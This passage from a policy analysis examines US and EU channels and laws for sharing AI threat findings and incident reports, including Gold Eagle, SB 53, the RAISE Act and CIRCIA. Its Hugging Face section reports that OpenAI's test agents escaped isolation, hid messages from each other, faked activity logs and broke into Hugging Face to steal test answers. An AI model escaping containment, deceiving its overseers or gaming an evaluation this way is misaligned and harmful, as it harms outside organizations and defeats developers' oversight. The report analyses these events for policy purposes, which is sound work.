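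The AI-ISAC also has no obvious home in government, because AI isn't one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that federal agencies manage. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation to create an AI sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Companies in a designated sector can get incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often free. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that frontier models will probably get this status one day, but he predicted that agencies would fight over which of them should lead.

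IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that the government doesn't need a new center. AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and phishing, another of those tools, has no ISAC of its own. The IT-ISAC already runs forums on AI threats, and each sector's center knows how an attack would affect its own members. Officials who have intelligence about AI threats can already give it to the existing centers.

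The IT-ISAC's last point is strong for misuse findings, though the IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome because it would have to compete with a new center for members and attention. A hospital under attack doesn't much care whether the criminals wrote their phishing emails with Claude or by hand, and the health sector's ISAC already knows whom to call. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities. The people who most need to hear about those are other developers' safety teams, and a center for software companies may have nobody who can interpret a test result about pathogens.

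### Gold Eagle

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 led to two new channels, one for software flaws and one for unreleased models. The order gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. Its staff would check reported flaws, set priorities for fixing them and help distribute the patches. They would also "deconflict" scanning. If five companies point their AI models at the same open-source code, its maintainers may get five reports of one bug, and a clearinghouse could divide up the scanning in advance.

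The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, when it was already operating, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story, describes it as a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services tell each other about flaws. Developers of open-source models can also take part. Anthropic was likely to join, having promised federal officials early access to some of its threat intelligence, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

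Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said Gold Eagle would coordinate patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". Experts consulted for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought such promises were overblown but agreed that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first. They are probably right on both counts. Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw, and repairs take skilled people. Mozilla could deal with most of Anthropic's 112 Firefox reports because it employs a security team, which many open-source projects don't have.

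At the launch, the administration hadn't explained how it would protect sensitive data or how Gold Eagle would fit with CISA's existing programs. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) points out that participants' core legal protections come from the 2015 sharing law, which Congress has since extended only to December 11.

Putting Gold Eagle in the Treasury may create another legal problem, because the 2015 law generally protects companies from lawsuits only if they share information through DHS's process. The exception for companies talking to their own regulators may help some banks. An AI developer that reported a flaw directly to the Treasury might not be protected, and would be safer reporting it through DHS or directly to the companies that need the information.

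### The pre-release review

The second channel is a voluntary review of new models. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides, using a classified threshold. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and officials choose together. Those partners might include banks or power companies that could use the model to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Trump wrote into the order that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing.

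Officials finished the framework for these reviews by early August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration hasn't classified the framework, but it decided not to publish it either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some of the contents:

- Only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks qualify, and the framework doesn't clearly define either condition.
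- The government must keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them.
- Officials from several agencies take part, with no single office in charge.

The security rules should lower D, the expected loss from public disclosure. But a developer would struggle to enforce them through the order, in which Trump said he was creating no rights enforceable against the government. If an official leaked details of a model, the developer would have to rely on trade secret law or a separate signed agreement.

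Even the companies that support the framework may not know its exact terms. At the August meeting, officials showed the final version but didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies have been working largely from memory, according to a later Axios report, also titled *Scoop* (2026). This is a problem because the arrangement depends on confidentiality terms, and a company's lawyers can't check a clause they aren't allowed to copy. Companies that officials didn't brief know even less, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that they won't opt in for that reason.

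Leaving out open models also limits what the review can find. A review before release could matter more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because restricting an open-weight model after release does little. Thousands of people may already have copies, and the developer can't withdraw the model or ban a dangerous user.

### The September accord and the task force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page safety accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four promises. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor to check it also. A committee of independent board members should oversee this work and make sure any problems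 get fixed.

Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The four promises give them few ways to do that, because each company's auditors report to its own board. Testers could report a serious finding to the directors without any rival, regulator or hospital learning of it. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which might lead to more sharing. Microsoft and Amazon, which exchange threat information with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, weren't among the signatories.

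On October 4, Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said CISA's absence could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators. CISA has lost many staff, but it still has regional advisers who know local operators, and the task force will need contacts like these.

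At its November 12 meeting, the task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026). Members also discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. They announced no new rule or protection.

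The task force can recommend that agencies be lenient with companies that report attacks, which would lower G, the expected loss from government action. But only a law can stop a customer from suing, and the law that already does so for many cyber reports was less than a month from expiring when the task force met.

### What developers and technology companies run themselves

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the only new channel through which developers are publicly known to have exchanged findings about their own models. It began in March 2025, the month DHS closed CIPAC, so large developers could evidently build a channel without a government partner. The agreement is limited by its small membership. A jailbreak that works on six companies' models may well work on xAI's too, but xAI isn't a member, and neither are the hospitals and power companies that would suffer from an attack.

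Anthropic took a different approach with Project Glasswing. In April 2026, the company judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their own software. This avoids much of the usual difficulty with sharing, because an organization that finds a flaw in its own code doesn't have to trust anyone else with it, and Anthropic doesn't have to describe the flaw to anyone. But Anthropic decides who takes part, and organizations it leaves out have no right to join.

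Glasswing's practical value is uncertain. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders need help finding flaws more than exploiting them. Their head start was also short, because Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards, on June 9.

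The newest proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance announced on August 4. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a draft under which organizations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. Reviewers would then examine everything involved, including the model, its safeguards and the people supervising it, and could publish tests and detection rules for others to use. No single company would control the findings.

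SAFE would cover a type of finding that existing systems handle badly. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during internal tests and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that in such cases there may be "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". Other developers could still learn which controls failed and what the models were trying to do.

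Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, but companies have the least reason to send them. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and fails, there is no victim to warn and no outsider who already knows. This creates a free-riding problem, because the company would spend staff time describing an embarrassing event and get little back unless others did the same. Confidentiality would reduce the embarrassment, but SAFE probably also needs to give contributors something others can't get, such as earlier access to its tests.

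| Channel | Who may join | What it would carry | Legal protection | Who pays | What has passed through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Undecided | AI threats and flaws | 2015 law, for cyber findings | Undecided | Nothing known |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers, infrastructure operators, open-source groups | Software flaws and patches | 2015 law, with a possible gap at the Treasury | Existing agency budgets | Not public |
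| Pre-release review | Developers of leading closed models | Models, and officials' assessments | Unpublished confidentiality terms | Agencies and developers | Not public |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six member companies | Flaws, jailbreaks, capability advances | The agreement, and the 2015 law for some findings | Member companies | Flaws and jailbreaks, in unknown numbers |
| Project Glasswing | Organizations Anthropic selects | Access to a model that finds flaws | Private terms | Anthropic supplies the model | Mythos Preview |
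| SAFE | Open to proposals | Incidents and near misses | Existing law only | Undecided | Nothing known |

### The PHP flaws

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Attackers could use the flaws to run their own code on a web server without logging in. The flaws were a good test of the channels set up that year because AI had helped find them and infrastructure operators use PHP.

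The researchers reported the flaws to PHP's maintainers, but the details leaked before the planned disclosure. According to Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, the maintainers warned the public that emergency patches would arrive at 14:00 UTC on October 21. The warning gave website owners time to prepare, but attackers also learned from it that PHP had a serious flaw and how long they had to find it.

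Sellers (2026) reported in *Global website alert over flaw puts advisor websites and client portals at risk* that European government sites and other major sites had gone offline for emergency patching while hackers were already probing for the flaws. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes* that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks by October 22.

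The warning spread mostly in public, through the maintainers' notice, security companies and the press. The Forum's agreement didn't apply because the flaws were in PHP, not in an AI model. The AI-ISAC and SAFE weren't running. Gold Eagle had been operating for three months and was meant for this kind of flaw, but it has no publicly known role in the response. It may have helped in private, for example by giving web security companies a filter rule before the patch was ready. If so, officials have missed a good opportunity to answer the skeptics by disclosing it.

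The most serious failure was the leak, and adding channels could make leaks more likely. Suppose each organization that receives a secret finding has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n recipients leaks it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of disclosing a finding, the chance that at least one does is about 6% with six recipients, as many as the Forum has members, and about 70% with 120, roughly the number of organizations behind SAFE. In the hypothetical hospital case, the developer stopped sharing once the chance of disclosure passed 9%, so it would share with nine recipients but not with ten. The 1% is invented, and a sensible exchange wouldn't send every finding to every member. But a clearinghouse that shares findings with more companies needs a good reason to include each one.

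Some site owners couldn't have acted on the warning anyway. PHP's maintainers don't issue official fixes for versions they have stopped supporting, so the owner of an old site had to upgrade it, protect it another way or take it down. A small town with no technical staff needs someone to do that work, and another alert wouldn't help much.

The warnings may also have exaggerated the immediate danger. Security firms expected mass attacks soon after the patches came out. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). A day later, CISA and researchers had confirmed successful attacks, and the slow start had led people to question the earlier warnings (Jones, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, 2026).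 Quick patching may have prevented mass attacks. Even so, owners who shut down their sites for little visible benefit may hesitate next time. A trusted center with data from many networks could help them judge how urgent a warning is.

The maintainers handled a third flaw differently, announcing it two days after the emergency patches and before they had a fix, according to The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Two Days After Emergency PHP2Shell Patches* (2026). The flaw affected only unusual setups, and owners could protect themselves by turning off one feature. Announcing it early made sense because anyone who read the warning could act on it the same day.

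### What has come back

Protected meetings are the most clearly restored channel, since companies can again advise officials in private through ANCHOR-CI. Legal protection has come back only in short extensions, so a new company deciding whether to invest in sharing can't count on having it next year.

The information that the government gives back has improved for a few large companies and probably worsened for everyone else. A developer in the pre-release review may learn what the NSA thinks of its model, and a trusted partner may use that model early. The public gets less than before because CAISI has stopped publishing assessments of leading American models. In August, Fortune listed the identity of the trusted partners among the open questions about the review, so a hospital may not know whether it could apply to become one.

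The government hasn't restored the money that let MS-ISAC send free warnings to thousands of small public bodies. MS-ISAC's parent organization is now working with OpenAI, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). State and local governments in the pilot will use OpenAI's technology to find vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first. This could help a great deal, because many local governments have fewer than five security staff. But a town using the tool would learn only about its own weaknesses and wouldn't be warned about recent attacks on its neighbors. It would also depend on OpenAI, which could end the pilot more easily than Congress could end a government program.

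### Whether a government can return on the old terms

Lawmakers can sometimes restore the legal basis for information sharing after it lapses. Congress revived the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 twice without changing its main protections. It is harder to restore companies' expectation that their partner will stay, because they have seen the government leave once.

Suppose a developer must spend $300,000 on lawyers, secure systems and staff to join a channel, and then gains $80,000 a year from it. If the chance that the government withdraws in any given year is q, the channel will last 1/q years on average, counting the year in which it ends. Ignoring interest, joining is worthwhile if

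$80,000 ÷ q > $300,000,

which means that q must be below about 27%. At 5% a year, the developer can expect $1.6 million in gains and will happily join. If one sudden withdrawal persuades it that the true figure is 30%, it expects only about $267,000 and stays out, even though the government is offering exactly what it offered before. Officials would have to raise the yearly gain above $90,000, pay some of the joining costs or make withdrawal harder.

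These invented numbers help explain why new participants should be harder to attract than old ones are to win back. A company that has already built its systems can't recover the $300,000, so it may resume sharing as soon as the channel reopens. A company that never joined would still have to pay the full cost. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance suspected the same pattern after the 2015 law's lapses.

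The largest AI developers have accepted new terms with little visible resistance, including in their testing agreements with CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls the May expansion of that testing a sharp change for an administration that had favored rapid innovation without guardrails. The new arrangements give security agencies a larger role and the public less information than the institute's first published tests did.

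Large developers have reasons to cooperate with the government even on terms they dislike, so their cooperation doesn't mean it has regained their trust. The government buys their products, can restrict their exports, and took an Anthropic model offline in 2026. A security researcher with one flaw to report, or a small lab that has never seen the testing framework, can more easily stay away. To bring them back, the government would probably need to publish its terms and commit to them beyond the next funding deadline.

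## Reporting duties as a substitute for voluntary sharing

A legal duty to report binds even a lab that distrusts the government and would stay out of a voluntary channel. The 2015 sharing law lets companies share and shields those that do, whereas a reporting duty penalizes those that don't report. In the hospital example with the higher legal risk, the developer kept quiet to avoid losing $70,000. If the law required a report and the fine for silence were $1 million, the developer would report if it thought the chance of getting caught was above 7%.

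A reporting duty doesn't depend on goodwill, but it covers only what legislators thought to include, and it needs a recipient who can understand the reports and act on them. It also doesn't require warning anyone else. Since July 2025, *N.Y. General Municipal Law Section 995-B* (Public.Law, 2025) has required New York's local governments to report cyber incidents to the state within 72 hours. A town that left MS-ISAC must still report an attack to the state, but MS-ISAC was the body that warned other towns.

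### The current rules

Four sets of rules matter most to AI developers in the United States.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code of practice | CIRCIA (US federal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duty from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | When CISA issues a final rule |
| What to report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents | Cyber incidents and ransom payments |
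| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office | CISA |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Officials must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public records law, and not usable as evidence in enforcement |
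| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Subpoenas, court action, possible loss of federal contracts |

**California.** SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

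- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means that a model contributes in certain ways to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

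ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* says the law requires developers to report only physical harm. That is slightly too narrow, because the last item on the law's list of reportable incidents doesn't require harm. But if a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft only if someone got hurt. The law also sets fines only for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so smaller developers must report incidents but face no fine if they don't.

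New York legislators first passed a broader bill that would have made developers report "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*. Such evidence could have included an alarming test result. Legislators later repealed that text and replaced it with the one in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose definitions are close to California's.

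New York's new version is stricter about timing than California's SB 53. In California, the reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a slow investigation can postpone the deadline. In New York, the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough to establish "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate text.

The state is still building the office that will receive these reports. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened its registration website on November 10. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes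 that the office can charge developers fees, which would protect it from the kind of budget cut that hit MS-ISAC.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines of two days for infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused but must still comply with the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, but not the reporting duty.

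Only the EU's fines are large enough to worry a big developer. A company with €20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for a first violation in either state.

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, but its reporting duties begin only when CISA issues a final rule. CISA missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and a target in May 2026. Poireault (2026), in *US*, reported on September 28 that the government hadn't said whether it would meet its newest target of September 2026. One expert he interviewed estimated that the rule would cover 316,000 organizations. A large AI developer might be covered as an information technology company.

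**Attempts to override the states.** In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that month. Illinois has since become the third state to pass such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and its law takes effect in 2027.

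California's legislators wrote SB 53 to allow for changes in federal rules, which is a useful precaution against a federal partner withdrawing. The state's emergency office may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state one. If the federal rule later becomes too weak, the office must end that arrangement, and the state duty applies again.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. This exception could weaken the law considerably. If the unpublished terms of the voluntary pre-release review forbid a developer from discussing a model with anyone else, the developer could argue that it is not allowed to report an incident to California.

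### Incidents and worrying test results

None of the four laws would have required Anthropic to report the flaws it found in Firefox. A vulnerability becomes an incident only when someone exploits it, and even then the duty to report usually falls on the organization under attack.

The state laws mostly don't cover misuse findings either. Apart from weapons and models that escape control, SB 53 covers only attacks and crimes that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight". The ShinyHunters affiliates directed their own break-ins, so Anthropic wouldn't have had to report them to California even if the damage had exceeded $1 billion. Under CIRCIA, a victim such as the energy company might have to report, but it may not know which AI model the intruders used. The EU's definition is broader because it includes harm that a model causes indirectly.

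Reporting duties fall furthest short of replacing voluntary sharing when the information is a dangerous-capability finding. Suppose a test shows that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. California's 15-day reporting deadline doesn't apply, because nobody has been hurt. If someone later used the model to kill 60 people, the developer would have to report the incident.

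The state could still learn something earlier. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose, they must also send the emergency office a summary of the risks from using models internally. Three months is a long wait for news of a model that can help make a pathogen, and a summary may leave out what an expert would most want to check. The EU's code is better because signatories must give the AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks, with test results, but officials would get it only around the time of the model's release.

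The state duties are also hard to enforce. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general must rely on journalists and whistleblowers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that in September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. A missing confidential report would be much harder for an outsider to notice than a missing public document.

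Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limits because they leave developers room to experiment and base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This argument has some merit for incident reports. If developers had to report every worrying test, they might run fewer tests, and a new state office couldn't read all the results. But a test showing that a model can help make a pathogen demonstrates a risk while there is still time to prevent the harm.

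### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

The first big test of SB 53 was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models, working as agents, were supposed to have no internet access, but they could download software packages through a server running Artifactory. They used that server to exchange messages and then to reach the internet.

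About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), a story for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, which they guessed it might be storing. They ran code in 41 worker processes on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

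| Date (2026) | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory during training | An internal OpenAI team |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue | OpenAI's responders |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI's responders |
| July 6 | OpenAI reports a flaw in Artifactory | JFrog, which makes it |
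| July 8–13 | Agents get out through another flaw and break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident | The public |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

OpenAI told the victim the same day it understood what had happened, and told the public the next day. In describing its initial response, OpenAI mentions working with Hugging Face, JFrog, outside lawyers, security consultants and two research groups, but does not mention any government agency. It later found that the agents had affected more outside organizations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

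California's emergency office decided that SB 53 didn't require a report. At a hearing on August 10, its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". That is clearly right for the parts of the definition that require deaths, injuries or $1 billion in damage, but less clearly right for the part about deception. Mission Local, citing the research group METR, reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked some of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed ExploitGym to test hacking, not to see whether models would mislead their developer. The company could reply that the episode didn't show a materially higher risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage, but it called the episode the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization.

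The other laws did not apply any more clearly. New York's law and CIRCIA weren't in force, and CIRCIA would have applied to Hugging Face only if CISA's rule covered a company of its kind and size. The EU's code comes closest to applying, since it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell, and the Act mainly covers models on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was a commercial model running with reduced safeguards.

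If the deception clause did apply, the value of the duty would depend on when the clock started.

| Clock starts | Due under California's 15 days | Due under New York's 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| June 27, first alarm | July 12 | June 30 |
| July 5, administrator break-in found | July 20 | July 8 |
| July 20, link to Hugging Face found | August 4 | July 23 |

OpenAI's public statement on July 21 came two weeks before the last California deadline, so a duty that began only when the company understood the incident would have added little. A report by June 30 would have come eight days before the agents escaped again. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have triggered a faster response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights them. But the staff who let the test continue on June 27 are unlikely to have reported it. A strict duty might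 have led them to ask a senior colleague, which could have been enough.

Even an early report might not have reached Hugging Face. Under SB 53, officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies. The law doesn't mention sharing them with companies at risk or rival developers. From 2027, the emergency office will also publish an anonymized annual report, so the public won't know which models were involved (Johnson, 2025). In Gordon and colleagues' model of two firms, compulsory sharing produced gains because each firm learned from the other, but a developer that reports to California doesn't get another firm's information in return.

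States may at least share the reports with each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests exchanging confidential AI reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help an emergency office with few AI specialists get a second opinion.

Voluntary disclosure was also incomplete. Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident that the company hadn't disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission, but they looked only at June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded.

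OpenAI's openness didn't protect it from investigation or a lawsuit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and issued a subpoena (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). He then sued in November, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The public has good reason to expect an investigation when a company's software breaks into another company. But a developer with a less visible incident may conclude it's better to say nothing.

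In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI had already been embarrassed by disclosing its own incident, and a stricter law would make its competitors disclose theirs too. This reason is self-interested but sensible, because a common duty to report removes the disadvantage of being the only company that discloses.

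The legislature doesn't appear to have acted on the request yet. When Governor Newsom announced new AI laws on September 30, he highlighted protections for workers, patients and consumers, but not incident reporting (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed getting enough information about serious incidents among the state's unfinished tasks. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the yearly review the law requires covers only which models and developers it applies to, not what counts as an incident.

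### Whether duties make companies record less

A company that must report what it knows has a reason to know less. It might skip an investigation, keep the findings out of writing, or describe an incident so vaguely that the report is useless.

Companies have hidden cybersecurity breaches from regulators and misled investors about them. A 2016 breach at Uber exposed data on 57 million people. The company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and have them sign nondisclosure agreements while federal regulators were investigating Uber over an earlier breach. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing that investigation. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyber risks to investors as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had broken in twice.

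*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with dozens of lawyers, investigators and insurers who handle breaches. Lawyers often told investigators not to write a full report, or not to recommend improvements in writing, because someone suing the company might obtain the document. This left the company's security staff with less to learn from. The lawyers mostly feared lawsuits, not reporting duties, so the study doesn't show that duties alone have this effect. But a report to the government is another document that a plaintiff or prosecutor might want.

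These cases show that some companies hide information, but they don't show that reporting duties do more harm than good. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compares US states before and after they required companies to tell people about stolen data. It estimates that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6%. That effect is modest, but no study has shown that voluntary sharing under the 2015 law reduced actual harm.

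Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by inviting pilots to report their mistakes, but many didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It has received more than two million, and it removes names and other identifying details before passing on the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Airlines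 must still tell accident investigators about crashes and certain serious incidents, so voluntary reports of near misses supplement the mandatory ones.

Denmark made near-miss reports compulsory for air traffic controllers in 2001. Controllers could be fined for not reporting, but those who reported within 72 hours were immune from punishment, except in cases such as accidents and sabotage. Officials who revealed a reporter's identity could face prosecution. Reports to the country's air traffic service rose from 15 in the previous year to 980, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). The Danish parliament introduced the duty and the protections together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed, and more reports don't necessarily mean safer flights. But the increase does show that a duty to report needn't lead people to hide their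 mistakes when they can be fined for staying silent and are protected if they report.

SB 53 has only some of these protections. It keeps incident reports out of public records, but it doesn't stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that sent it. CIRCIA bars that use but lets regulators investigate the incident by other means. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks pointed out to Poireault that the protection also excludes answers a company gives only under subpoena. This gives companies a good incentive to report on time, because they would lose the protection by waiting.

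Copying CIRCIA's rule would make companies less afraid to report under California's law without excusing careless testing. NASA's anonymity would be harder to copy. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, but only a few companies could have a thousand AI agents break into a well-known website, and engineers at the others would probably guess which one it was. A neutral body could still collect near misses that never reached the outside world, such as the alarm on June 27. Nvidia's alliance proposed SAFE for such reports, but a private exchange can't promise that a regulator will be lenient.

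## How far the cybersecurity evidence applies to AI developers

Most of the evidence about what happens when a government partner leaves comes from cybersecurity. Applying it to AI requires arguing that because withdrawal reduced participation among organizations that share cyber threat information, it will also reduce sharing by AI developers. The comparison dates back to at least 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested sharing some information about AI capabilities only with trusted parties and called ISACs a "somewhat analogous" approach.

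The inference has a weakness even within cybersecurity, because participation and sharing don't always change together. MS-ISAC lost about 70% of its members but kept almost all its sensors. The inference also assumes that AI developers resemble the organizations that left or stopped talking. Many towns left because they couldn't pay, and oil and gas companies stopped talking after they lost their closed meetings. The largest AI developers can pay and have found private ways to talk to each other, but some of their findings are much harder to share than a warning about phishing.

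### Fewer parties, with more money

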